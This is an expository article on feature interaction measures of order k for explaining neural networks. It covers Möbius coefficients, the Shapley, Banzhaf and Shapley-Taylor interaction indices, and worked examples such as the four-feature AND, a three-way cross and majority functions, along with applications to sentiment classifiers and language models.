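# Feature interaction measures of order k: what explanations of neural networks detect when groups are limited in size

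## Feature interactions and the limit on group size

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature, such as a word in a sentence or a pixel in an image, a number for its contribution to the output. Feature interaction measures extend this to groups of features, so that a pair of words can receive a score separate from the scores of the two words. The number of possible groups doubles with every added feature, so researchers usually set a limit k on group size. An interaction measure of order k is a rule that gives one score to every group of at most k features. Most of the mathematics comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a joint payoff among players who can form coalitions.

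### Words that act together

A sentiment network outputs a positive number for praise and a negative number for complaint. The word "good" raises the output in most sentences but lowers it after "not", as in the review "The plot is not good". A single score for "good" has to cover both effects, so it can't show whether the network handles the negation correctly. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020) argued in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* that negation should appear as an interaction between "not" and the word it modifies, and that a network without this interaction needs fixing.

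Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, compared two networks on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a pretrained language model that they had fine-tuned on film reviews, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence. A smaller convolutional network, trained from scratch, classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. Their pairwise measure gave "not" and "bad" a positive interaction in DistilBERT, but gave mostly negative interactions in the convolutional network, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

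Scores for single words can also mislead even when they are a defensible way to divide the output among the words. For the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report in *SPEX* that single-word methods credit both "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment. This is defensible because hiding "never" turns the output from positive to negative. But a reader of the two scores would conclude that the model treats "fails" as praise, when the positive sentiment comes from the double negative.

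### From a network to a value function

To measure the effect of a group of words, we need the network's output when only part of the sentence is present. The value function v gives this output. For a group S of features, v(S) is the model's output when the features in S keep their real values and the rest are replaced. This replacement is called masking, and the substituted values are called the baseline. An input with n features can be masked in 2^n ways. Masking every feature gives v(∅), and masking none gives v(N), the output on the full input.

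The output has to be a single number. For a sentiment classifier, Kang and colleagues use the logit of the positive class, the raw score before the network converts it to a probability. For generated text, they measure the probability the model assigns to its original answer when parts of the input are masked.

An ordinary network has no setting for "word absent", so masking always simulates absence. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identified 26 explanation methods that rely on simulated removal. Some replace the removed features with zeros or default values, others average over many replacement values, and a few train a separate model for each set of features. For text, Dhamdhere and colleagues list replacing the word's embedding (the numbers that represent the word inside the network) with zeros, or replacing the word with one outside the model's vocabulary. For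 numerical features, they use the average over the training data.

There are two main ways to average over replacements. Suppose the features are a house's floor area and number of rooms. To mask the number of rooms, one can draw room counts from all houses in the data, which produces some unrealistic houses, or only from houses with the same floor area. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two value functions are equal only if the features are independent of each other. Covert and colleagues argued that only the second, conditional form is consistent with the axioms of probability. But it requires estimating how all the features depend on one another, which Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, consider infeasible in high dimensions. For that reason,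 a fixed baseline is the most common choice in practice.

Whether two features interact can depend on the baseline. Suppose a model outputs the product of two features, and the input is (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), changing either feature alone to its input value leaves the output at 0, but changing both raises it to 1, so the entire effect is due to interaction. With the baseline (1, 0), the first feature already has its input value, and changing the second alone raises the output to 1, so there is no interaction.

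An interaction score reflects both the model and the baseline, and no neutral baseline seems to exist, at least for sound. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026) replaced the entire recording with a filler signal, and each kind of filler produced its own profile of sound classes in the classifier. The size of the effects also depends on the baseline. In the tests of *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), a method for networks that read graphs such as molecules, the standard deviation of v was about 0.2 when the average node filled the masked places and about 6.5 when ones filled them. The method's estimates for single nodes stayed close to the exact scores under every baseline (a cosine similarity of at least 0.976), but for pairs the similarity fell from about 0.87 to 0.72 with the baseline of ones.

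### Discrete derivatives and Möbius coefficients

Keep the rest of the review in place and treat only "not" and "good" as features. Suppose the network's outputs are these:

| Words present | Output v |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "not" | −1 |
| "good" | 3 |
| "not" and "good" | −2 |

If the words acted independently, the two together would give −1 + 3 = 2. The output is −2, so their joint effect is −4. This number is the discrete derivative of the pair. For two features i and j, added to a set T of features already present, the definition is

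Δ_ij v(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

The interaction between features i and j is zero when j changes the output by the same amount with or without i. It is positive when the features reinforce each other, and negative when they weaken or reverse each other's effects or when they carry the same information, so that the second adds little to the first.

For larger groups, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, give the definition as a recursion: take the derivative for all members of the group but one, compute it once with the last member present and once without, and subtract. For three features this combines eight outputs. The output with all three counts positively, the three outputs with two of them negatively, the three with one of them positively, and the output with none negatively. In general,

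Δ_S v(T) = the sum, over all groups L inside S, of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(T ∪ L),

where |S| is the number of features in S. The alternating signs remove the effects that smaller parts of S already have.

The value still depends on T. Two words may interact in one context and not in another. The Möbius coefficient a(S) settles the matter by taking T to be empty:

a(S) = the sum, over all groups L inside S, of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(L).

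The coefficient of a group S is the part of the output that depends on exactly that group. Game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend, and some machine-learning papers call it the synergy of S. For the empty group, it is v(∅). In the example, the coefficients are −1 for "not", 3 for "good" and −4 for the pair.

The coefficients add back up to the outputs. For every group S, v(S) is the sum of the coefficients of all groups inside S, with S itself and the empty group included:

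v(S) = the sum of a(T) over all T inside S.

For the two words this gives 0 − 1 + 3 − 4 = −2, as in the table. No other assignment of numbers to groups has this property for every S. We can picture v as a set of switches, one for each group, where the switch for T adds a(T) to the output when every member of T is present. Game theorists call a function with just one switch, which adds 1, a unanimity game. Every value function is a weighted sum of unanimity games.

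Researchers now compute these coefficients for large language models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the sentence "He is a green hand", in which "green" and "hand" mean "beginner" only as a pair. The interactions match the model's output exactly on all 2^n maskings, but this is an algebraic identity that holds for any function of n features, whatever happens inside it. The paper therefore goes too far in treating the match as a theoretical guarantee that the interactions are patterns the model uses. Its measurements are better evidence. In a variant of the method that also has switches of the type "at least one of these words", the strongest 3% or 5% of the interactions nearly reproduced the outputs over all maskings.

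### The Shapley value and completeness

A list of 2^n coefficients is an exact account of the value function, and for all but the smallest inputs nobody can read it. At the opposite end stands the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a game and which gives one number per feature. Start from the fully masked input, add the features one at a time in a random order, and record how much the output changes when feature i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the average of this change over all orders:

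φ(i) = the sum, over all groups S without i, of |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)).

The two words can be added in only two orders. Adding "not" first changes the output by −1, and adding it second changes the output by −2 − 3 = −5, so its Shapley value is the average, −3. Adding "good" first changes the output by 3, and adding it second changes the output by −2 − (−1) = −1, so its Shapley value is 1.

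The same numbers follow from the Möbius coefficients. The Shapley value divides each coefficient equally among the members of its group, so "not" receives −1 plus half of −4, and "good" receives 3 plus half of −4. The interaction is now part of the two single scores and can't be recovered from them. A second network in which "not" always contributes −3 and "good" always contributes 1, regardless of the other words, would also have Shapley values of −3 and 1. The two networks would get identical explanations, even though only the first reverses the effect of "good" after "not".

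Janizek and colleagues found a similar failure in Integrated Gradients, a single-feature method that adds up the network's slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Their network computed the exclusive or of two features, so its output was high if exactly one was on and low otherwise. With a baseline of zeros, the input with both features on received the same attributions as the input with both off. An ideal exclusive or has Möbius coefficients of 1 for each feature and −2 for the pair when both are on. If both are off, the input is the baseline, so there is no difference in output to explain.

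In both word examples the Shapley values add up to v(N) − v(∅), here −3 + 1 = −2. This property is called completeness, or efficiency in game theory, and it means that the scores sum to the output on the full input minus the output on the baseline. In *Distributing Synergy Functions*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) defend completeness by arguing that it lets us read a score as the amount by which a feature or group moved the output. Janizek and colleagues write that without completeness, the scale of the scores for pairs is hard to interpret.

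The Shapley value is the only way of scoring features that meets completeness and three other conditions: linearity (the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores), symmetry (features that play the same role get the same score) and the dummy condition (a feature with no effect gets zero).

### How many groups there are

Explanations that score every group of up to k features range between the n Shapley values and the 2^n Möbius coefficients. Muschalik and colleagues describe k as adjusting the explanation from the simplest, at k = 1, to the most faithful, at k = n, where the usual extensions of the Shapley value become the Möbius coefficients. The number of groups is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n, 1) to C(n, k). For an input of 100 features, such as a moderately long paragraph, this number grows with k as follows.

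| Size limit k | Groups of exactly k features | Groups of at most k features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 5,050 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 166,750 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 4,087,975 |
| 100 | 1 | about 1.27 × 10^30 |

A person can look through a hundred scores, or skim five thousand pairs once a computer has ranked them. Four million scores for one paragraph would themselves need explaining, and producing them also requires running the model many times. Limits on group size are therefore usually small, and pairs are the most common choice.

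If the model has a non-zero Möbius coefficient on a group of more than k features, the explanation has no entry for that group. A complete measure must still produce scores that sum to v(N) − v(∅), which includes the coefficient, so it has to assign the coefficient to smaller groups. The score of a smaller group, such as a pair or a single word, then includes an effect that the group does not have alone. A measure that is not complete may count the coefficient more than once, or leave it out, in which case the scores no longer account for the output.

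Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend the definition of interaction measures of order k to continuous inputs. They also give a formula for the score of a group S under any linear measure that leaves interactions of size k or less on their own groups. The score is the sum of the measure's score for the part of the model that belongs to S and whatever S receives from all groups larger than k. The explanation shows only this sum, so a high score for a pair of words may come from the pair itself or from a group of ten words that includes it.

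### The four-feature AND

The four-feature AND is the smallest function that shows this clearly at limits of one, two and three. Its output v is 1 on the group of all four features and 0 on the other fifteen groups, including the empty one.

Every Möbius coefficient on a group of three or fewer features is zero, because it is a sum of zeros. The coefficient on the full group of four is 1, because the only non-zero term in its sum is the output 1, which has a positive sign. The function is therefore a unanimity game and consists entirely of an interaction among four features.

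At k = 1, the Shapley value gives each feature in a four-feature AND a score of 1/4, because the output rises only when the last feature is added, and each feature comes last in a quarter of the orderings. The scores are complete, since they add up to 1. But a model that adds 1/4 for each feature present has the same scores, even though it behaves differently. When two of the four features are masked, it outputs 1/2, while the AND outputs 0.

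At k = 2 there are four single scores and six pair scores. Symmetry forces the singles to share one value p and the pairs to share one value q, and completeness requires

4p + 6q = 1.

Infinitely many pairs of numbers satisfy this. One can assign everything to the single features (p = 1/4, q = 0), assign everything to the pairs (p = 0, q = 1/6), or give each feature 1 and each pair −1/2, which would suggest that the features interfere with each other. Tsai and colleagues note that linearity, symmetry, completeness and the dummy condition determine a unique measure at k = 1 but not at any higher limit. Each measure therefore needs a further principle to choose p and q, and completeness by itself is weak evidence that the individual scores are right. At k = 3 there is a third unknown, for the four groups of three, and the interaction among all four features has its own entry only at k = 4.

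Language models also show interactions among four words. Qin and colleagues asked models which of several animals does not lay eggs, with dogs among the choices. In one case the interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" had a strength of 0.5175, compared with 0.6242 for the pair "lay" and "eggs". After they changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the prompt, the strength of the four-word interaction fell to −0.0594, while that of the pair changed only slightly, to 0.6076. An explanation limited to pairs would have had to spread the four-word effect and its drop over smaller groups, or omit both.

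### What "order" refers to

Papers on interactions use "order" for different quantities, sometimes with the same symbols. Dhamdhere and colleagues call the size limit k the order of explanation, while Tsai and colleagues call it the maximum interaction order and write it ℓ. "Order" can also mean the size of a single group. When Qin and colleagues report that larger models and models with supervised fine-tuning have more stable "low-order interactions", they mean interactions among few words. In this sense, the four-feature AND contains an interaction of order 4, even in an explanation with k = 2.

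Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Note*, use "order" to mean the number of other features that form the context of a pair. They fix two features i and j and average the discrete derivative Δ_ij v(S) over all sets S of exactly m other features. The order m runs from 0 to n − 2, but the group that receives the score always has two members. In their example, a picture of a face, i and j are the two eyes and the m other features are the visible parts of the face around them.

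For the four-feature AND, the score of any pair is 0 at m = 0 and m = 1, and 1 at m = 2, because two features interact only when the other two are present. A "second-order" score can therefore reveal an interaction among four features. In other functions, as Zhang and colleagues note, the score at m = 2 with a and b as context combines the effects of the pair alone, the pair with a, the pair with b, and all four features together. They therefore define a purified version that subtracts the effects from smaller contexts. It equals the average Möbius coefficient over all groups of m + 2 features that contain the pair.

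## From the Shapley interaction index to Shapley-Taylor, 1999–2020

Game theorists defined interaction scores for groups of any size about twenty years before machine-learning researchers took them up. Grabisch and Roubens (1999) began *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players in cooperative games* by noting that a high Shapley value doesn't show whether a player is productive alone or works well with one particular partner. They wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody in cooperative game theory had considered interaction before, though Dhamdhere and colleagues credit Guillermo Owen with a version for pairs in 1972. One application was to decisions with several criteria, which take the place of the players. For example, a car buyer may give extra credit to a car that is both safe and cheap.

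### The recursive axiom

Grabisch and Roubens looked for a rule that gives a score I(S) to every group S, and they started from three conditions. Linearity and symmetry carry over from the Shapley value. Their dummy condition concerns a player who adds the same amount to every coalition. That player's own score must equal this amount, and every larger group that contains the player must score 0. They proved that any rule with these properties is a weighted sum of discrete derivatives,

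I(S) = the sum, over all groups T outside S, of p · Δ_S v(T),

where the weight p depends only on the number of players in S, in T and in the whole game. The proof uses the conditions one at a time. Linearity makes I(S) a weighted sum of the outputs v. The dummy condition gives opposite weights to any two coalitions that differ by one member of S, which produces the alternating signs of the discrete derivative. Symmetry then removes any dependence on which particular players are in S and T.

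Grabisch and Roubens determined the weights with a recursive axiom, which derives the score of a group from the scores of smaller groups. For two features i and j, the interaction is the score of i when j is always present, minus the score of i when j is always absent. For a larger group, it is the interaction among all members but one when that one is always present, minus the same interaction when that one is always absent.

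In the four-feature AND, if feature j is always present, the function becomes an AND of the other three, and the Shapley value of i is 1/3. If j is always absent, the output is always 0, and so is the Shapley value of i. The interaction between i and j is the difference between these two values, 1/3.

A second version of the axiom fuses i and j into one player that is either wholly present or wholly absent. The interaction is the fused player's score, minus i's score in a game without j and j's score in a game without i. In the AND, the fused player is one of three players who are all needed, so it scores 1/3. Each feature scores 0 without the other, so the interaction is again 1/3. Grabisch and Roubens proved that the two versions are equivalent whenever the first three conditions hold.

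Applying the axiom repeatedly reduces every group score to scores of single features, so a rule for scoring single features also determines the scores of all groups. Tsai and colleagues consider this the axiom's main weakness. They find the axiom less natural than the conditions behind the Shapley value, because it serves to make the answer unique and may sacrifice other desirable properties to do so.

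### The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices

With the Shapley value as the rule for single features, the recursion produces the Shapley interaction index:

I(S) = the sum, over all groups T outside S, of |T|! · (n − |S| − |T|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! · Δ_S v(T).

If we fuse the members of S into one player and put it in a random order with the remaining features, the weight of T is the probability that exactly the features in T come before the fused player. When S is a single feature, these weights give the ordinary Shapley value.

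Zhang and colleagues show that these weights make a pair's score the plain average of the context scores they define, each computed with a fixed number m of other features. For the AND, those scores were 0, 0 and 1 at m = 0, 1 and 2, so the average is again 1/3.

The Banzhaf interaction index extends a different rule for single features, named after John Banzhaf, who published an analysis of weighted voting in 1965. It gives every context the same weight, as if a coin toss decided whether each other feature is present:

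I(S) = 1 / 2^(n − |S|) times the sum, over all groups T outside S, of Δ_S v(T).

In the four-feature AND, a pair interacts only when the other two features are both present. The Banzhaf index gives equal weight to the four possible combinations of those two features, so the pair scores 1/4. A single feature changes the output only when the other three are present, so it scores 1/8. The four single-feature scores add up to 1/2, but completeness requires a total of 1, so the Banzhaf index isn't complete even at k = 1.

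The Banzhaf value has an additive merging property instead of completeness. If two features are merged into one, the merged feature's score is the sum of their separate scores. In the AND of four features, each feature scores 1/8. Merging two of them leaves an AND of three, where each feature scores 1/4, which equals 1/8 + 1/8. The Shapley value lacks this property, since the merged feature would score 1/3 while the two separate scores add up to 1/2. Grabisch and Roubens showed that extending the merging property to groups gives an axiom that can replace the recursive axiom in the characterization of the Banzhaf index.

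Both indices are weighted sums of the Möbius coefficients a(T). For each group T that contains S, the Shapley interaction index adds a(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1) to the score of S, and the Banzhaf index adds a(T) / 2^(|T| − |S|). The coefficient of a large group thus counts toward the score of every smaller group inside it, with less weight the more the two groups differ in size.

These scores also have a geometric interpretation, which becomes important for the Shapley-Taylor index. Suppose each feature i is present independently with probability x_i, and let f(x_1, …, x_n) be the expected output. This function, the multilinear extension of v, extends v from the 2^n maskings, which are the corners of a cube, to the whole cube. For the AND it is the product x_1x_2x_3x_4, and its derivative with respect to x_1 and x_2 is x_3x_4. At the corner where all features are absent, this derivative is 0,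 the Möbius coefficient of the pair. At the centre of the cube it is 1/4, the Banzhaf score. Its average along the diagonal from the empty corner to the full one is the integral of t² from 0 to 1, or 1/3, the Shapley interaction score. The same relations hold for every value function and every group.

### Scores that exceed the output

These formulas do not depend on the size limit k. A pair in the four-feature AND has a Shapley interaction score of 1/3 whether the explanation is limited to pairs or includes groups of three or four. This is convenient, because raising the limit adds new scores without changing the old ones. But it also means that the explanation is not complete at any limit above 1 unless the additional scores happen to cancel.

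The reason, according to Tsai and colleagues, is that the single scores are the Shapley values, which already add up to v(N) − v(∅). The scores of all larger groups would therefore have to add up to zero, and in general they don't. In the AND at k = 2, the four singles contribute 4 × 1/4 = 1 and the six pairs contribute 6 × 1/3 = 2, so the total is 3, while the output is 1. At k = 3, the four groups of three add 1/2 each, which brings the total to 5.

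This problem can occur even without a limit on group size. In the earlier example with the words "not" and "good", the Shapley values are −3 and 1 and the pair's score is −4. Every possible group has a score, but the scores add up to −6 while the output is −2. The sum counts the pair's effect twice, once as the pair's own score and again split equally between the two words' Shapley values.

This matters less for Grabisch and Roubens's purpose. They regarded the complete list of 2^n scores as another representation of the game, from which an invertible transformation recovers v, just as one does from the Möbius coefficients. The score of a pair {i, j} also has a clear meaning by itself, as the amount by which j's presence changes i's Shapley value. The problem arises when someone reads the scores as shares of one prediction, as users of feature attributions usually do.

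### k-additive functions

In 1997 Grabisch introduced k-order additive measures, which have no interactions among more than k features. A value function is k-additive if every group larger than k has a Möbius coefficient of zero. A 1-additive function is a sum of effects of single features, and a 2-additive function adds effects of pairs. In decision making, this limit keeps the number of coefficients manageable. With ten criteria, a general function has 1,023 coefficients, not counting the one for the empty group, but a 2-additive function has only 55, ten for single criteria and 45 for pairs.

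If v is k-additive and S has k members, no larger group contributes to the score of S, so both the Shapley and the Banzhaf interaction index give S its own Möbius coefficient. The scores of smaller groups still include effects from the larger groups that contain them, which is why the scores for "not" and "good" do not add up even though every function of two features is 2-additive. The four-feature AND is not k-additive for any k up to 3, because its only non-zero Möbius coefficient belongs to the group of four.

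### The Shapley-Taylor index

Dhamdhere and colleagues wanted interaction scores that add up, so their new measure drops the recursive axiom to satisfy completeness. They released a preprint in February 2019 and published the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2020. Google also lists the work under an earlier title, Agarwal (2019), *A New Interaction Index inspired by the Taylor Series*, whose abstract presents it as a contribution to cooperative games.

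In the Shapley-Taylor index with size limit k, the score of a group S with fewer than k members is its Möbius coefficient, Δ_S v(∅). If S has exactly k members, its score is an average over all orderings of the features, as in the Shapley value. Each ordering contributes the discrete derivative of S, computed with the features that come before every member of S present.

For the four-feature AND at k = 2, the ordering a, b, c, d gives the pair {c, d} a score of 1. Features a and b come before both members of the pair, and with a and b present, adding c and d together raises the output to 1 while adding either one alone does nothing. The pair {b, d} gets 0, because only a comes before both members and the output stays at 0 without c. Every ordering gives 1 to the pair that comes last and 0 to the other five. The six pairs come last equally often, so each scores 1/6 on average. The single features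 score 0, because none of them changes the output alone. The scores add up to 1 within each ordering, and therefore also on average.

The Shapley interaction index fuses the pair into a single player, which changes the probabilities. With only two other players in the ordering, the fused pair comes last a third of the time. Each pair has its own set of orderings in which it is fused, so the pairs' scores need not add up to 1.

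For a group S of exactly k features, the average over orderings has a closed form:

I(S) = k/n times the sum, over all groups T outside S, of Δ_S v(T) / C(n − 1, |T|).

For the AND at k = 2, only the context containing both other features contributes, and it gives 2/4 × 1/3 = 1/6. At k = 1, the formula becomes the Shapley value.

Much of the difference between the two indices comes from how they weight contexts. For a pair in a game of four features, the Shapley interaction index gives contexts of 0, 1 and 2 other features a total weight of 1/3 each, while the closed form of Shapley-Taylor gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Shapley-Taylor favours small contexts because the context consists of the features that come before both members of the pair in a random ordering, and a long run of such features is less likely than a short one.

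The scores of the indices on the four-feature AND are as follows.

| Measure | Limit k | Each single | Each pair | Each group of three | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | – | 3 |
| Shapley interaction index | 3 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 2 | 1/8 | 1/4 | – | 2 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 4 |
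| Shapley-Taylor | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | – | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

A pair's Shapley-Taylor score depends on the limit k. It is 1/6 at k = 2 and 0 at k = 3, where the index assigns the whole effect to groups of three. Readers therefore need to know k to interpret a pair's score.

### Five axioms and a unique measure

Dhamdhere and colleagues characterize their index by five axioms: linearity, the dummy condition of Grabisch and Roubens, symmetry, completeness and a new one, interaction distribution. For any constant multiple of the unanimity game on a group T, the new axiom requires every group strictly inside T with fewer than k members to score 0. A pure interaction among four features therefore contributes nothing to the scores of single features at k = 2, or to the scores of single features and pairs at k = 3.

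These axioms determine every score. By linearity, it is enough to know the scores for the unanimity games, because every value function is a weighted sum of them. Consider the unanimity game on a group T. Features outside T have no effect, so the dummy condition gives 0 to every group that contains one. What remains is the groups inside T, and there are two cases:

- If T has fewer than k members, the interaction distribution axiom gives 0 to every smaller group inside T. Only T itself is left, and completeness requires its score to be 1.
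- If T has k or more members, the axiom gives 0 to all groups with fewer than k members. The groups of exactly k members inside T have equal scores by symmetry, and by completeness these add up to 1, so each is 1 / C(|T|, k).

For a general function, the index is the sum of these scores weighted by the Möbius coefficients. A group of exactly k features receives its own coefficient in full, plus a share a(T) / C(|T|, k) from every larger group T that contains it.

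Without the interaction distribution axiom, the other four would not determine how a large interaction is split between singles and pairs. The published version describes one alternative, which applies the Shapley value twice. On the AND, the first application gives each feature 1/4. The second divides each quarter equally among the four features, so every feature assigns 1/16 to itself and 1/16 to each of the others. Adding the amounts that the two features in a pair assign to each other gives 1/8 per pair and 1/16 per single, for a total of 1. Dhamdhere and colleagues write that singles and pairs get equal shares in this scheme, which is true only if the two amounts in each pair count as separate entries. They leave open which axiom would single out this division.

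The interaction distribution axiom reflects a choice about where to assign interactions among more than k features. Its advantage is that the score for any group of fewer than k features measures only that group's own effect. The score for a group of exactly k features combines its own effect with effects from larger groups. Dhamdhere and colleagues call these scores "reductive" and point out that the Shapley value has the same defect at k = 1. Tsai and colleagues object that the axiom favours the largest groups at the expense of smaller ones, which led them to propose their own measure in 2022.

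Because the index satisfies completeness, it also loses the recursive property, so the score of a pair i and j no longer measures how much the presence of j changes the score of i. In the AND of four features, when j is present, the function reduces to an AND of three, where i scores 0 at k = 2. When j is absent, the function is always 0 and i again scores 0. The recursion would therefore give the pair a score of 0 − 0 = 0, but its Shapley-Taylor score is 1/6.

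### The link to the Taylor series

A Taylor series approximates a function near a point using its derivatives there, with a remainder term for the error. The Shapley-Taylor index applies this to the multilinear extension f along the diagonal of the cube. Let g(t) be the expected output when each feature is present with probability t. Then g(0) = v(∅) and g(1) = v(N), so the change from g(0) to g(1) is the total that a complete explanation has to divide.

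Expand g at t = 0 and stop after the terms of order k − 1. The term of order j is the sum of the derivatives of f, at the empty corner, with respect to all groups of j features. These derivatives are the Möbius coefficients, and they are also the Shapley-Taylor scores of the groups below the limit. The remainder divides into one integral for each group S of exactly k features:

I(S) is the integral from t = 0 to 1 of k(1 − t)^(k − 1) times the derivative of f with respect to the members of S, evaluated at the point (t, …, t).

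For the four-feature AND, g(t) = t⁴. At k = 2 the only term before the remainder is the first derivative at 0, which is 0. The remainder for each pair is the integral of 2(1 − t)t², or 2 × (1/3 − 1/4) = 1/6. The Shapley interaction index integrates t² without the factor 2(1 − t), so it equals 1/3.

The analogy can mislead about the size of the remainder. People usually use Taylor series close to the point of expansion, where the remainder is small. Here the expansion starts at the fully masked input and has to reach the full input, so the remainder can be large, and for the AND it is the entire output. The scores of single features at k = 2 are also computed from extreme inputs. For a review of twenty words, the score of "good" is the output with only "good" unmasked minus the output with everything masked.

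### A sum with a three-way cross

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared their index with the Shapley interaction index on two functions whose structure is known. One is a linear model with a product term,

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c · x₁x₂x₃,

where each x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call the product a cross. Each feature adds 1 by itself, and all three together add a further c. With explanations limited to pairs, one would expect each feature to score 1 and the three pairs to share c equally. Shapley-Taylor gives this result, with 1 for each single and c/3 for each pair.

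For a three-feature interaction with coefficient c, the Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, so the pairs add up to 3c/2. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe this as inflation and show that it grows with the number of features in the interaction. In an AND of n features, each pair scores 1/(n − 1), and the pairs add up to n/2. With 20 features, the pair scores total 10 for an output of 1, while the Shapley-Taylor pair scores total 1. No fixed rescaling could correct this inflation for a model with interactions of several sizes.

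The value c/2 is still correct under the recursive axiom, which defines the interaction between two features as the difference in one feature's Shapley value when the other is always present and when it is always absent. When feature 2 is always present, the remaining function is x₁ + x₃ + c · x₁x₃ plus a constant, and feature 1 has a Shapley value of 1 + c/2. When feature 2 is always absent, feature 1 has a Shapley value of 1, so the difference is c/2. The same cross term produces this difference for all three pairs, so adding the pairs together overcounts it.

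One can restore completeness by correcting the single scores. Dhamdhere and colleagues define a main effect for each feature as its Shapley value minus half of its interactions with all other features, a correction that the n-Shapley values of 2022–2023 extended to larger groups. They state the result for this function as 1 − c/3. Their own formula gives a different number. The Shapley value of each feature is 1 + c/3, and it takes part in two pairs that score c/2 each, so the main effect is

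1 + c/3 − ½ · (c/2 + c/2) = 1 − c/6.

The total confirms this. Three main effects of 1 − c/6 and three pairs of c/2 add up to 3 + c, the output on the full input. With main effects of 1 − c/3, the total would be 3 + c/2. The error appears in the 2020 preprint, and the ICML version by Dhamdhere and colleagues repeats it, along with the statement that the main effect turns negative when c is larger than 3. The correct threshold is 6. Their criticism still holds, since with c = 12 the main effect would be −1 for a feature that always raises the output by at least 1.

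### The majority function

The other test function outputs 1 if at least half of the features are present and 0 otherwise. With three features, any two are enough. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair a score of 0, even though adding any pair to the fully masked input changes the output and adding any single feature does not.

The zero comes from cancellation. If the third feature is absent, the output requires both members of a pair, so their discrete derivative is 1. If it is present, either member is enough and adding the other changes nothing, so the derivative is −1. The Shapley interaction index weights the two cases equally. Shapley-Taylor weights them 2/3 and 1/3, so the pair scores 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

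The cancellation happens for every majority function with more than two features, because the output depends only on how many features are present. For any such function, the intermediate outputs cancel when a pair's discrete derivatives are averaged over all context sizes. The average equals the change from adding the last feature minus the change from adding the first, all divided by n − 1. In a majority vote, neither the first nor the last feature changes the result, so the average is 0. In the four-feature AND, only the last feature changes the result, by 1, and the formula again gives 1/3.

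The Shapley interaction index does give larger groups non-zero scores, but these are hard to interpret. The group of all three features scores −2. Dhamdhere and colleagues plotted the sum of the scores over all groups for growing numbers of features and found that it diverges and switches sign. Calculated from the Möbius coefficients, the sum is −1 for three features, 2 for four, 7 for five and −8 for six, while the output to be explained is always 1. Dhamdhere and colleagues also claim that, for a given number of features, the scores of all groups with two or more members have the same sign, so cancellation can't explain the changes in sign. This claim, which also appears in the ICML version, is wrong for four features, where each group of three scores −1/2 and the group of four scores 3.

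For a majority function of n features, Shapley-Taylor at k = 2 gives each feature 0 and each pair 2/(n(n − 1)). Dhamdhere and colleagues reasonably conclude from this that majority functions are "all about interaction", but the scores don't identify the kind of interaction. Symmetry and completeness alone force the same scores for any function that depends only on the number of features present, rises from 0 to 1 and needs at least two features to do so. The following table compares three such functions of four features.

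| Features needed for an output of 1 | Shapley interaction index, each pair | Shapley-Taylor at k = 2, each pair | Shapley-Taylor at k = 3, each pair | Shapley-Taylor at k = 3, each group of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 (majority) | 0 | 1/6 | 1 | −5/4 |
| 3 of 4 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 4 of 4 (AND) | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/4 |

At k = 2, Shapley-Taylor gives the same scores to a function in which any two features are enough and one in which all four are needed (the AND). The Shapley interaction index does not detect the majority function's pairwise interactions, but it does distinguish that function from the AND. Raising the Shapley-Taylor limit to 3 distinguishes the majority function from the other two, which still have the same scores.

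### Sentiment, house prices and reading comprehension

Dhamdhere and colleagues describe their main contribution as theoretical, but they also applied their index to three trained models. For sentiment, they used a convolutional network trained on film reviews and masked words by setting their embeddings to zero. They computed scores on a hundred test sentences and picked out word pairs with large interactions. The scores below come from their preprint and are fractions of the total change in the output.

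| Sentence | Score of the pair | Their reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed" | 0.778 | negation |
| "Watching these eccentrics is both inspiring and pure joy" | 0.1 | "both" strengthens "inspiring" |
| "A crisp psychological drama (and) a fascinating little thriller" | 0.48 | "crisp" counts for more at the start of a review |
| "With three excellent principal singers, a youthful and good-looking diva" | −0.224 | the interaction has the opposite sign to the main effects |
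| "Australian actor/director John Polson and … make a terrific effort" | −0.545 | the network discounts praise in the third person |

The negation example is the most convincing, because the network must combine the two words to get the sentence right, and the pair accounts for more than three quarters of the change. The explanations for "A crisp" and for the third person are guesses based on individual sentences. Moving "crisp" to the middle of the review, or rewriting the sentence about Polson in the first person, would have tested them.

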